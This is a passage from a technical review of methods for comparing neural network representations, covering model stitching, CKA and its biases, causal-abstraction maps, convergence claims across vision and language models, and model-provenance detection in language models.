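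Direct matching fails on the same pair. Since x₁x₂ is uncorrelated with both squares, the best affine prediction of (x₁², x₂²) is always (1, 1), and the combined network outputs 1 for every input. In the other direction, from A to B, no affine map gives the right output, so both methods fail. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore pass or fail a stitching test depending on how the researcher fits the map and which network comes first.

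### Layers that match everything

Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested both methods on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all image classifiers. Networks of the same type differed only in their random initialization. The first test checked whether each method rated a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. The second test, from Kornblith and colleagues, checked whether each method could match a layer to its counterpart in another network. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have twelve.

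| Method | Same layer, ResNet | Same layer, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Remaining error of the direct match | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Under task-loss matching, a layer often scored as more similar to another layer than to itself. Near-ties explain some of these failures, since many pairs of layers had relative accuracies of 0.99 or 1.00. But pairs of distant layers had those scores too. In a ResNet, activations from the last block could replace those from the first with no loss of accuracy, even though the signal then went through seven of the eight blocks twice.

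Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the map was producing activations that the receiving layers don't normally receive. They trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its usual activations from those that unrelated images produce, then measured how well it separated mapped activations from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is complete separation. The map from the last block to the first scored 1.00. Mapped activations were also easy to separate from normal ones for most other pairs of layers, except when early layers were matched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Task-loss fitting had started from the direct-matching solution, so the training itself had moved the activations away from their normal range.

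The perfect accuracy shows that the passed activations contain enough information to identify the image's class, but not that the first and last blocks do similar work. A classifier's activations at its last block already largely determine which class it will predict, so the map only has to encode that class in a form the receiving layers classify correctly.

Direct matching mostly kept activations within the normal range when its similarity score was high. It also did well on tests modelled on Ding and colleagues' benchmark. On the vision transformers, when the researchers deleted components, its rank correlations with differences in probe accuracy were 0.86–0.92, compared with 0.63–0.84 for linear CKA. When they varied the layer and random start, the correlations were 0.89–0.92 for direct matching and 0.86–0.88 for linear CKA. But direct matching was barely better than guessing at finding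 the corresponding layer in another transformer, so these results don't make it a general replacement for CKA.

### Networks that rely on different information

A stronger criticism is that stitching can succeed even when the two networks respond to different features of the input. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one classifier to recognise handwritten digits regardless of the background colour and another to recognise the colour regardless of the digit. They fitted a map between the two classifiers on images where each digit always had its own colour. At every layer tested, the combined network was more accurate than the digit classifier on its own.

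Every digit in those images appears in its matching colour. Images that pair digits with the wrong colours would reveal the difference, because the combined network depends on activations from a classifier trained to ignore shape.

Other tests by Smith and colleagues removed all the shared information. They passed activations from plain coloured images with no digits to a classifier trained on grey digits, and fitted the map so that each colour produced a different digit label. Accuracy was 100%. It was also 100% when they replaced the activations with random noise arranged in ten clusters, one for each label.

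Clusters make this easy because an affine map can send ten points to any ten destinations, as long as the original points don't all lie in a space of fewer than nine dimensions. If the receiving layers have an activation that produces each label, the map can send each cluster to the activation for its label. The maps in these experiments had somewhat less freedom because they applied the same matrix at every position in the image. Accuracy fell as the researchers increased the noise until the clusters overlapped, which supports this explanation.

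Some pairs had low accuracy when activations were passed to early blocks. Clustered noise reached only 4–5% accuracy when fed into the first two blocks of an ImageNet classifier, but 97–100% from the third block on. Activations from an ImageNet classifier achieved 88% on ten image classes when passed to the final layer of a birdsong classifier, but only 15% when passed to its first block. The birdsong classifier is 78% accurate at its own task. The final-layer result is weak evidence about the birdsong classifier, because fitting an affine map just before a linear classifier is almost the same as training a new classifier.

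Smith and colleagues also doubt that a failed stitch shows a lack of similarity, since the researcher may not have found a good map. Balogh and Jelasity think task-loss matching is still suitable for showing dissimilarity. A failure is more informative when the fitting method is known to find good maps for similar networks, but even an exhaustive search over affine maps can fail when two networks compute the same function, as A and B do.

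Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the criticism and propose a fix. They first show that direct matching has the same problem. They trained a classifier on photographs with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class, then stitched it to one trained on ordinary photographs. In deep layers, every fitting method produced high similarity scores.

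Their fix uses pairs of images that produce almost the same activation in the first network. To make each pair, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the activation nearly matches that of a real image. They fit the map on these artificial images, with the second network's response to them as the target, and test it on real ones. The map works if both networks rely on the same features, because the second network's responses to the two images in each pair are then also similar. Otherwise, the map learns a correspondence that fails on real images.

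With this change, agreement between the pixel-reading classifier and the ordinary one fell to chance in the deeper layers. It fell less for two classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. The main conclusions also held for vision transformers. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of functional similarity to check the scores against, and they tested only image classifiers. Extending the method to language models would take further work, because text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can.

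### Joining two language models

The clearest evidence that networks can be stitched together despite low CKA comes from language models. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined Pythia to RWKV. Pythia is a transformer with 6.9 billion parameters, and RWKV is a recurrent model of similar size that carries a fixed-size state from token to token instead of using softmax attention. They chose versions with the same tokeniser, both with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which makes stitching easier.

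The adapter is a small network trained to convert the residual stream of either model into that of the other. It has 268.5 million parameters, about 2% of the two models' total. It was trained to reconstruct each model's activations from a shared internal code, and to produce similar codes for the two models' activations on the same token. Training used no labels and did not run the layers that receive the converted activations.

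Before conversion, the two models looked almost unrelated. Linear CKA averaged 0.05 between layers in the same position and 0.03 between other pairs. Yet the combined models answered multiple-choice science questions far better than the 25% expected from guessing:

| Model | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | 65.3% | 81.0% |
| RWKV alone | 61.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 layers of Pythia, then 27 of RWKV | 62.2% | 69.2% |
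| 5 layers of RWKV, then 27 of Pythia | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| 25 layers of Pythia, then 7 of RWKV | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| 25 layers of RWKV, then 7 of Pythia | 47.0% | 51.1% |
| Pythia stopped after 5 layers | 26.8% | 30.5% |

The last row shows that five layers of Pythia had not already computed the answers, so RWKV's layers were doing useful computation on Pythia's activations.

An affine map fitted directly from one network's residual stream to the other's predicted about half the variance on unseen text. When this map replaced the adapter at the join after five layers, the combined network scored 60.2% on ARC-Easy with Pythia first, nearly as high as with the adapter, but only 41.9% with RWKV first.

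Kotama and colleagues don't explain why CKA was so low. One possible reason is that they calculated CKA on the raw activations, where a few very large coordinates can dominate, whereas the adapter first rescales every coordinate to the same variance. Calculating CKA after the same rescaling would test this.

None of the combined models matched Pythia, and the difference was statistically significant in all 16 comparisons. They did much worse on Wikipedia articles, a kind of text the adapter hadn't been trained on. Perplexity there was 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia, but 45.0 for the combined model that began with five Pythia layers and 93.9 for the one that began with five RWKV layers. Replacing the adapter with an affine map fitted on Wikipedia text reduced the 45.0 to 21.7, so at least part of the failure came from the text used to fit the map rather than from a basic incompatibility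 between the models.

Accurate conversion didn't guarantee good answers. With RWKV first, the adapter recovered about 57% of the variance in Pythia's activations whether the join came after 5 layers or 25, but accuracy on ARC-Easy was 59.6% with the earlier join and 47.0% with the later one. Kotama and colleagues cite a similar result by Zhang and Xin, who found a linear map between small Pythia models that explained 88% of the variance after normalisation. The receiving model still did worse on tasks that required several steps of reasoning when its activations were replaced with the converted ones. The unexplained part of an activation may be small but still contain information that the next layers depend on.

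### Maps that do the work themselves

The freedom to choose a map causes the same difficulty in causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model given a sentence about two people first records the order of their names and then uses that order to choose the next name. The researcher runs the model on two sentences, takes the part of the activation thought to hold the order from one run, and inserts it into the other. The swap succeeds if the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of successful swaps is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

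A variable such as name order may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first fits an invertible map that gathers it into a few coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map turns the result back into an ordinary activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any invertible function, the test is empty. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task, under these conditions:

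- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always give different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

The conditions suggest that such a map can work like a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can find the value of the algorithm's variable for that input and store it in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can look up an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, even if the network never computed the variable.

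The theorem about lookup tables wouldn't matter much if training couldn't find such maps, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible nonlinear maps on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task about two names. The maps reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

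Not every match succeeded in practice. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, the match for one algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps having too little capacity.

Restricting the map makes the test informative again. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a common version, distributed alignment search, which keeps the network frozen and looks for a small set of perpendicular directions along which to swap activations. Such a linear map can't hold an arbitrary lookup table. But it will miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, and researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example in a pretrained large language model. It also reported that some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear maps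 too permissive.

Other restrictions concern where the variable is and how far a swap moves the activation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) requires each concept to come from its own block of coordinates, because agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a variable is represented. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses linear maps partly so that the size of each edit can be compared with the changes that ordinary swaps produce. This comparison offers some protection against the abnormal activations that Balogh and Jelasity found.

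Requiring the stitching map to be linear isn't enough, since Smith and colleagues successfully stitched clustered noise with little more than a linear map. The researcher also has to limit what the map can learn from the labels. Direct matching does this by not using labels. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* suggests stitching from a network with random weights to measure how much of the accuracy the map can achieve by itself. If a random network does as well as a trained one, the result gives no information about what the trained network learned. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off the map's complexity against accuracy, so reporting results for several maps is more useful than reporting them for one.

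### Usable information on particular inputs

When these controls hold, a successful stitch shows that the first network's early layers supply the information that the second network's later layers need for the tested inputs, in a form that a simple map can convert. It doesn't test the first network's own later layers, because they never run. For example, network B squares x₁x₂, while the copy cubes it. Passing the copy's middle activation to B's last layer without conversion reproduces B's output exactly, even though the two networks compute different functions.

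The result also depends on the inputs used to fit and test the map, so stitching can miss a backdoor that those inputs don't trigger, just as a similarity score can. The choice of layers matters too. If the join is near the start, the second network does nearly all the computation, so success may only require the map to pass on which tokens the text contains. If the join is near the end, the first network has already done most of the computation, and the map may only need to translate its answer. Joins in the middle are more informative, but there are 1,024 ways to pair the layers of two 32-layer models. Kotama and colleagues tested the accuracy of joins at four depths, always between layers in the same position, although by CKA the same-position layer was the best match for only 2 of RWKV's 32 layers.

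## Comparisons of trained language models

Researchers also compare trained models without altering them or joining two together. Much of this work responds to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that neural networks are representing data in increasingly similar ways. As vision models and language models grow, their representations become more alike in which inputs they place near each other. Huh and colleagues proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they likened to Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

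A vision model and a language model can't take the same input, so the test uses 1,024 images with matching texts. The vision model receives the image and the language model the text, and each pair supplies one row to each activation matrix. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the main measure was nearest-neighbour overlap. Here, for each image, it counts how many of the ten nearest images have texts that are also among the ten nearest to that image's text.

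### Correcting the convergence claim for chance

Pairs of large models can have higher similarity scores than pairs of small ones even when their activations are unrelated. Greater width increases the small-sample bias in ordinary linear CKA. Greater depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

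*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both by putting shuffled data through the whole analysis:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the texts so that they no longer match the images, using the same shuffle at every layer, and keep the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times and find the threshold that only 5% of the results exceed.
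4. Subtract the threshold from the original score, divide by 1 minus the threshold, and replace any negative result with 0.

For example, an original score of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.25. Correcting each pair of layers separately wouldn't be enough, because choosing the highest corrected score would bring back the bias from depth.

The paper applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before correction, linear CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' performance ranking, and Procrustes distance, treated as a similarity, correlated at 0.89. After correction, these correlations fell to 0.45 and 0.39, while those for nearest-neighbour overlap and CKNNA stayed near 0.85 and 0.87. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, which it calls the Aristotelian hypothesis.

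The correction therefore leaves the main measure behind the original claim intact but removes much of the support from CKA. The trend in CKA "largely disappears", in the paper's words, but not completely, since a correlation of 0.45 is still positive.

### Neighbours, distances and larger samples

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all the points with the least total length.

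Tree overlap also rose with model size after correction for chance, and across the 204 pairs its rank correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half the tree, so the two measures are partly based on the same links.

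Their evidence about distances is more useful. They gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|log r|/τ), where r is the ratio of its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If a link is 10% longer in one model, its weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost zero when τ is 0.01. At these settings, nearest-neighbour overlap fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and tree overlap fell to 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%. Some decline was inevitable, as You and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, the increase in overlap with model size also weakened as they required closer agreement on distances.

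Even neighbour agreement depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap between vision and language models fell when the collection grew from 1,024 samples to millions and the number of neighbours stayed fixed. The ten nearest neighbours are roughly the closest 1% of 1,024 images but the closest 0.001% of a million, so agreeing on them requires much finer distinctions. Overlap remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the models share a coarse arrangement. It was also stable between models of the same modality, which makes this less of a problem for comparing two language models.

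Even if all the measurements agreed, a philosophical objection would remain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure doesn't establish that models represent the same reality, because that also requires a criterion for what their internal states are about. These tests also didn't measure whether the more similar models behaved more alike.

### Unrelated language models with similar activations

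Tang and colleagues studied provenance, meaning whether one language model derives from another. Companies want to know this when they suspect someone of copying a model's weights, and several detection methods treat high CKA as evidence of copying. Tang and colleagues compared seven models, none derived from another: Falcon3-7b, Llama-3.1-8b, Mistral-7b, OLMo-2-7b, Qwen2.5-7b, Qwen2.5-14b and Qwen3-1.7b. They used 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and recorded the last token's activation at each layer.

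The debiased scores reported earlier come from this comparison. They ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 for trained models, with an average of 0.69, and averaged 0.46 with random weights. Even Llama-3.1-8b and Mistral-7b, which come from different developers, scored 0.774. Training therefore made these models considerably more alike, but much of the similarity was there without it.

Some comparisons give much lower scores. Linear CKA averaged 0.05 between corresponding layers of Pythia and RWKV, even though the two models could work together after stitching. The studies used different models, texts and preprocessing, so it isn't clear which of these explains the difference in scores.

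Tang and colleagues then added the Instruct version of each model, which its developer had made by training the original, or Base, version further to follow instructions. At layer 18, debiased CKA averaged 0.801 between Base and Instruct versions of the same model and 0.646 between unrelated models. The averages differ substantially, but the ranges overlap. Qwen3-1.7b-Base scored lower with its own Instruct version (0.674) than with Qwen2.5-7b-Base (0.685).

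"Unrelated" here means only that neither model derives from the other. The two Qwen models come from the same developer and may share much of their training data. A low score between Base and Instruct versions isn't necessarily an error, since instruction training changes how a model responds. The overlap in scores is a serious problem for someone trying to prove copying. But Tang and colleagues didn't test similarity in behaviour, so the overlap doesn't show that CKA fails to measure it.

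### Comparing changes from layer to layer

Their alternative, TrFP, compares how activations change as they pass through a model. At each layer, for each prompt, it records three numbers:

- the length of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, divided by the length of the stream before the layer;
- the change in that ratio since the previous layer;
- the distance between the stream after the layer and its initial value.

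If a layer adds a vector of length 2 to a stream of length 10, the first number is the ratio of the two lengths, 0.2. If the previous layer's ratio was 0.15, the second number is the difference between the ratios, 0.05. The method subtracts each number's average over the prompts at that layer, then divides by its typical variation across the whole model. The result describes which prompts lead a layer to change the stream more than usual, and by how much.

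To compare two models, TrFP matches layers at the same relative depth, calculates the cosine between the two sets of three numbers for each prompt, and averages over prompts and layers. A 32-layer model run on 200 prompts requires only 19,200 numbers. The three numbers depend only on vector lengths, so rotating the residual stream doesn't change them.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on 56 models from the same seven families, including fine-tuned, merged, distilled and compressed versions. They counted a pair as related if it scored at least 0.5.

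| Method | What it compares | Mean score, related pairs | Mean score, unrelated pairs | Related pairs identified | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights as they stand | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that don't depend on neuron order | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Activations at one layer | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Responses along chosen concept directions | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% |
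| AttnDiff | Differences in attention patterns | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns make the CKA-based methods (REEF, CREF and AttnDiff) look weaker than they are, because 0.5 is a poor threshold for scores that average about 0.7 between unrelated models. A higher threshold would reject many more unrelated pairs, but it couldn't perfectly separate the Base and Instruct comparisons, because their ranges overlap even with debiased CKA.

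The weight-based methods had the opposite problem. They gave unrelated models scores near zero but missed some heavily modified copies. For example, Llemma-7b was made by training Llama-2-7b further, on 700 billion tokens by Tang and colleagues' count. PCS scored the pair at 0.51 and ICS at 0.02, while REEF scored it at 0.998 and TrFP at 0.9995. When the researchers shuffled the neurons and the coordinates of the attention layers and residual stream without changing the model's function, PCS fell to 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7b and 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8b. The other methods stayed close to 1.

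The Llemma result is impressive for detecting origin, but it also shows why a score near 1 is weak evidence that two models compute the same function. Prolonged further training had changed what the model could do, but neither REEF nor TrFP detected much difference. TrFP could also give a low score to two networks that compute the same function, because their layer-to-layer changes will differ if they do the work in different layers. This is useful in a provenance test, since independently trained models are likely to divide the work differently, but it makes a low score hard to interpret as a difference in function.

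One experiment tested whether someone could train a copied model to evade detection. The attacker knew how TrFP worked but not which prompts the owner would use. Training drove the similarity score from near 1 towards −1 on the attacker's prompts, but the score stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret prompts. Stronger attacks damaged the model's performance. The same altered model could therefore appear related to the original or opposite to it, depending on the prompts. Scores varied less across ordinary choices of text, and the related model scored much higher than the others on all five datasets tested.

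### Similar activations on problems that models get wrong

If similar activations reflected a shared understanding of a problem, one might expect models' activations to be most alike on the problems they solve. *Convergence Without Understanding* tested this on the 91 pairs formed by 14 instruction-trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks covering school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations.

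Linear CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, at 0.645 and 0.584. Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters left the CKA gap about the same size, and the gap was larger in four Base models.

The result varied by subject, however. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 on common misconceptions, but by only 0.007 on everyday situations. In mathematics, it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). The paper suggests that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, but it describes this explanation as post hoc and in need of separate testing.

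Activations were more similar, as measured by CKA, on problems where the two models in a pair gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). CKA was also higher when both were wrong (0.959) than when both were right (0.897). The groups varied in size from pair to pair, and ordinary CKA tends to be higher on smaller groups, so this comparison needs repeating with debiased CKA or groups of equal size.

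The paper proposes an explanation based on attention. In six models, heads spread their attention more evenly on problems that fewer models solved. Evenly spread attention comes close to a plain average of the prompt, which would look similar in any model, whereas focused attention can differ between models. The evidence is a moderate correlation, between 0.41 and 0.48 in absolute value, and the paper did not test whether altering attention changes CKA.

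### Before and after the decision

The same study also split each model's layers into two stages at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. The paper concludes that models process their inputs similarly but produce answers differently.

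That is plausible, but the boundary only marks when correctness becomes predictable, and the model may settle on an answer at a different point. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two analyses paired or averaged the layers very differently. Confirming a sharp boundary between shared and individual processing would require one consistent way of matching layers.

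A further experiment tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict from one model's activations whether that model answers correctly was 66% accurate on another model's activations, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed 1.5% of answers on the few problems that every model solved, and 5.5% on a larger set that at least ten models solved.

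The directions removed in the paper carry a signal about whether the model will be right. The result shows that this shared signal has little effect on answers, and a model can answer a question without using it. The paper takes the result as evidence that shared information has little effect on answers, but it did not test the other shared directions, which might carry the content of the answer.

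Results for untrained models also differ. Here, models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, whereas Tang and colleagues found that training raised similarity from 0.46 to 0.69. Small-sample bias may explain part of the difference, since only Tang and colleagues used debiased CKA for this comparison. Without debiasing, unrelated random activations of width 4,096 would score about 0.84 on 800 inputs. The bias can't easily explain the whole difference, because nearest-neighbour overlap, which has almost no such bias, was also higher between untrained models (0.592) than between trained ones (0.435).

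The inputs may also affect the similarity scores. Problems from four benchmarks differ in length and format, and two untrained models could get a high score just because both separate the benchmarks. Comparing both sets of models on both sets of prompts, with debiased CKA, would help settle whether training makes language models more alike.

### Cooperation between similar models

The best evidence that activation similarity goes with behaviour in language models comes from the games that Potter and colleagues had models play together. Their 23 models form 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself. They calculated CKA from the last token of each prompt, averaged it over all pairs of layers, and compared it with the results of four cooperative games:

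- In word guessing, the game described earlier, the guesser gets the secret word's first letter and a one-word hint.
- In the public good game, each model decides how much money to put into a shared pot, which grows by 30% before the two divide it equally. Contributing nothing benefits a player at the other's expense.
- In divide-a-dollar, each model demands a share of a dollar, and neither gets anything if the demands add up to more than a dollar.
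- In the number game, each model tries to choose two thirds of the average of both models' numbers.

The table gives the estimated increase in each result if CKA rose from 0 to 1, for each of the four sets of text used to measure CKA.

| Result | Encyclopedia text | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 88.2% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 59.4% |
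| Money in the public good game | 34.8% | 32.4% | 33.0% | 29.8% |
| Money in divide-a-dollar | 29.9% | 15.3% | 16.2% | 13.7% |
| Score in the number game | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 3.4% |

All sixteen effects were statistically significant, but the pairs' scores did not cover the full range from 0 to 1. On encyclopedia text, they ran from 0.106 to 0.92, so the increase in correct guesses given earlier was 66.2% rather than the 88.2% expected over the full range. The effect in the number game was small partly because always choosing 0 is the best strategy for two perfectly rational players, whatever their activations look like.

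A model that plays well with every other model could create a misleading correlation if it also had high CKA with all of them. Potter and colleagues accounted for this by estimating each model's general tendency separately in their regression. They also checked whether similar models did well merely because they made similar choices. After they controlled for the difference between the two models' choices, the effect of CKA remained significant in the public good game and divide-a-dollar, but not in the number game.

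Another analysis controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokeniser or differed in size. CKA still had the largest effect, but cooperation differed by only an estimated 0.060 standard deviations between the lowest and highest similarity. This estimate may not be comparable with the 66% increase in correct guesses, because the games use very different scales and pooling them could inflate the standard deviation. Estimating the effect separately for each game, with the same controls, would better show its practical size.

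In creative tasks where two models shared ideas before writing, more similar pairs produced fewer distinct answers, and their answers stayed closer to what each model wrote alone. Answer quality did not consistently rise or fall with similarity.

These results are compatible with those on problem difficulty. Potter and colleagues compared pairs of models to see which cooperate better, while *Convergence Without Understanding* compared sets of problems to see where models look most alike. Two models could be more similar than most pairs, cooperate well, and still resemble each other most on problems they both get wrong. Potter and colleagues also found that the association between similarity and cooperation was strongest in the first third of the layers. They suggest that successful pairs share a basic understanding of words and meanings, which needn't involve similar reasoning.

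### Different reasons for the same score

Qwen3-1.7b-Base had nearly the same similarity score with its own Instruct version as with a separately trained model. The Base and Instruct versions share their original weights. The similarity with the separately trained model may come from training data, the training objective, the architecture or the structure of the questions, and the score can't separate these causes.

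Comparisons of existing models can still help predict which models will work well together. A developer choosing a pair could use CKA as one piece of evidence without knowing why the models are similar, provided they resemble those that Potter and colleagues tested. But making two models' activations more alike might not make them cooperate better, since an unmeasured cause, such as overlapping training data, could produce both the similarity and the cooperation. Potter and colleagues note that there is currently no direct way to measure that overlap.

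Counting pairs can also overstate the amount of evidence. The 91 pairs in *Convergence Without Understanding* come from only 14 models, so one unusual model affects 13 pairs. Developers tend to use similar data and designs, so few existing models differ in only one respect.

*Convergence Without Understanding* cites work by Li and colleagues that identifies overlap in datasets and tasks as a cause of representational similarity. Separating this cause from others requires training new models, for example by varying how much data two models share while keeping the architecture and objective fixed. Measuring how often these models agree on new inputs could also test whether shared data raises activation similarity and behavioural similarity by the same amount.
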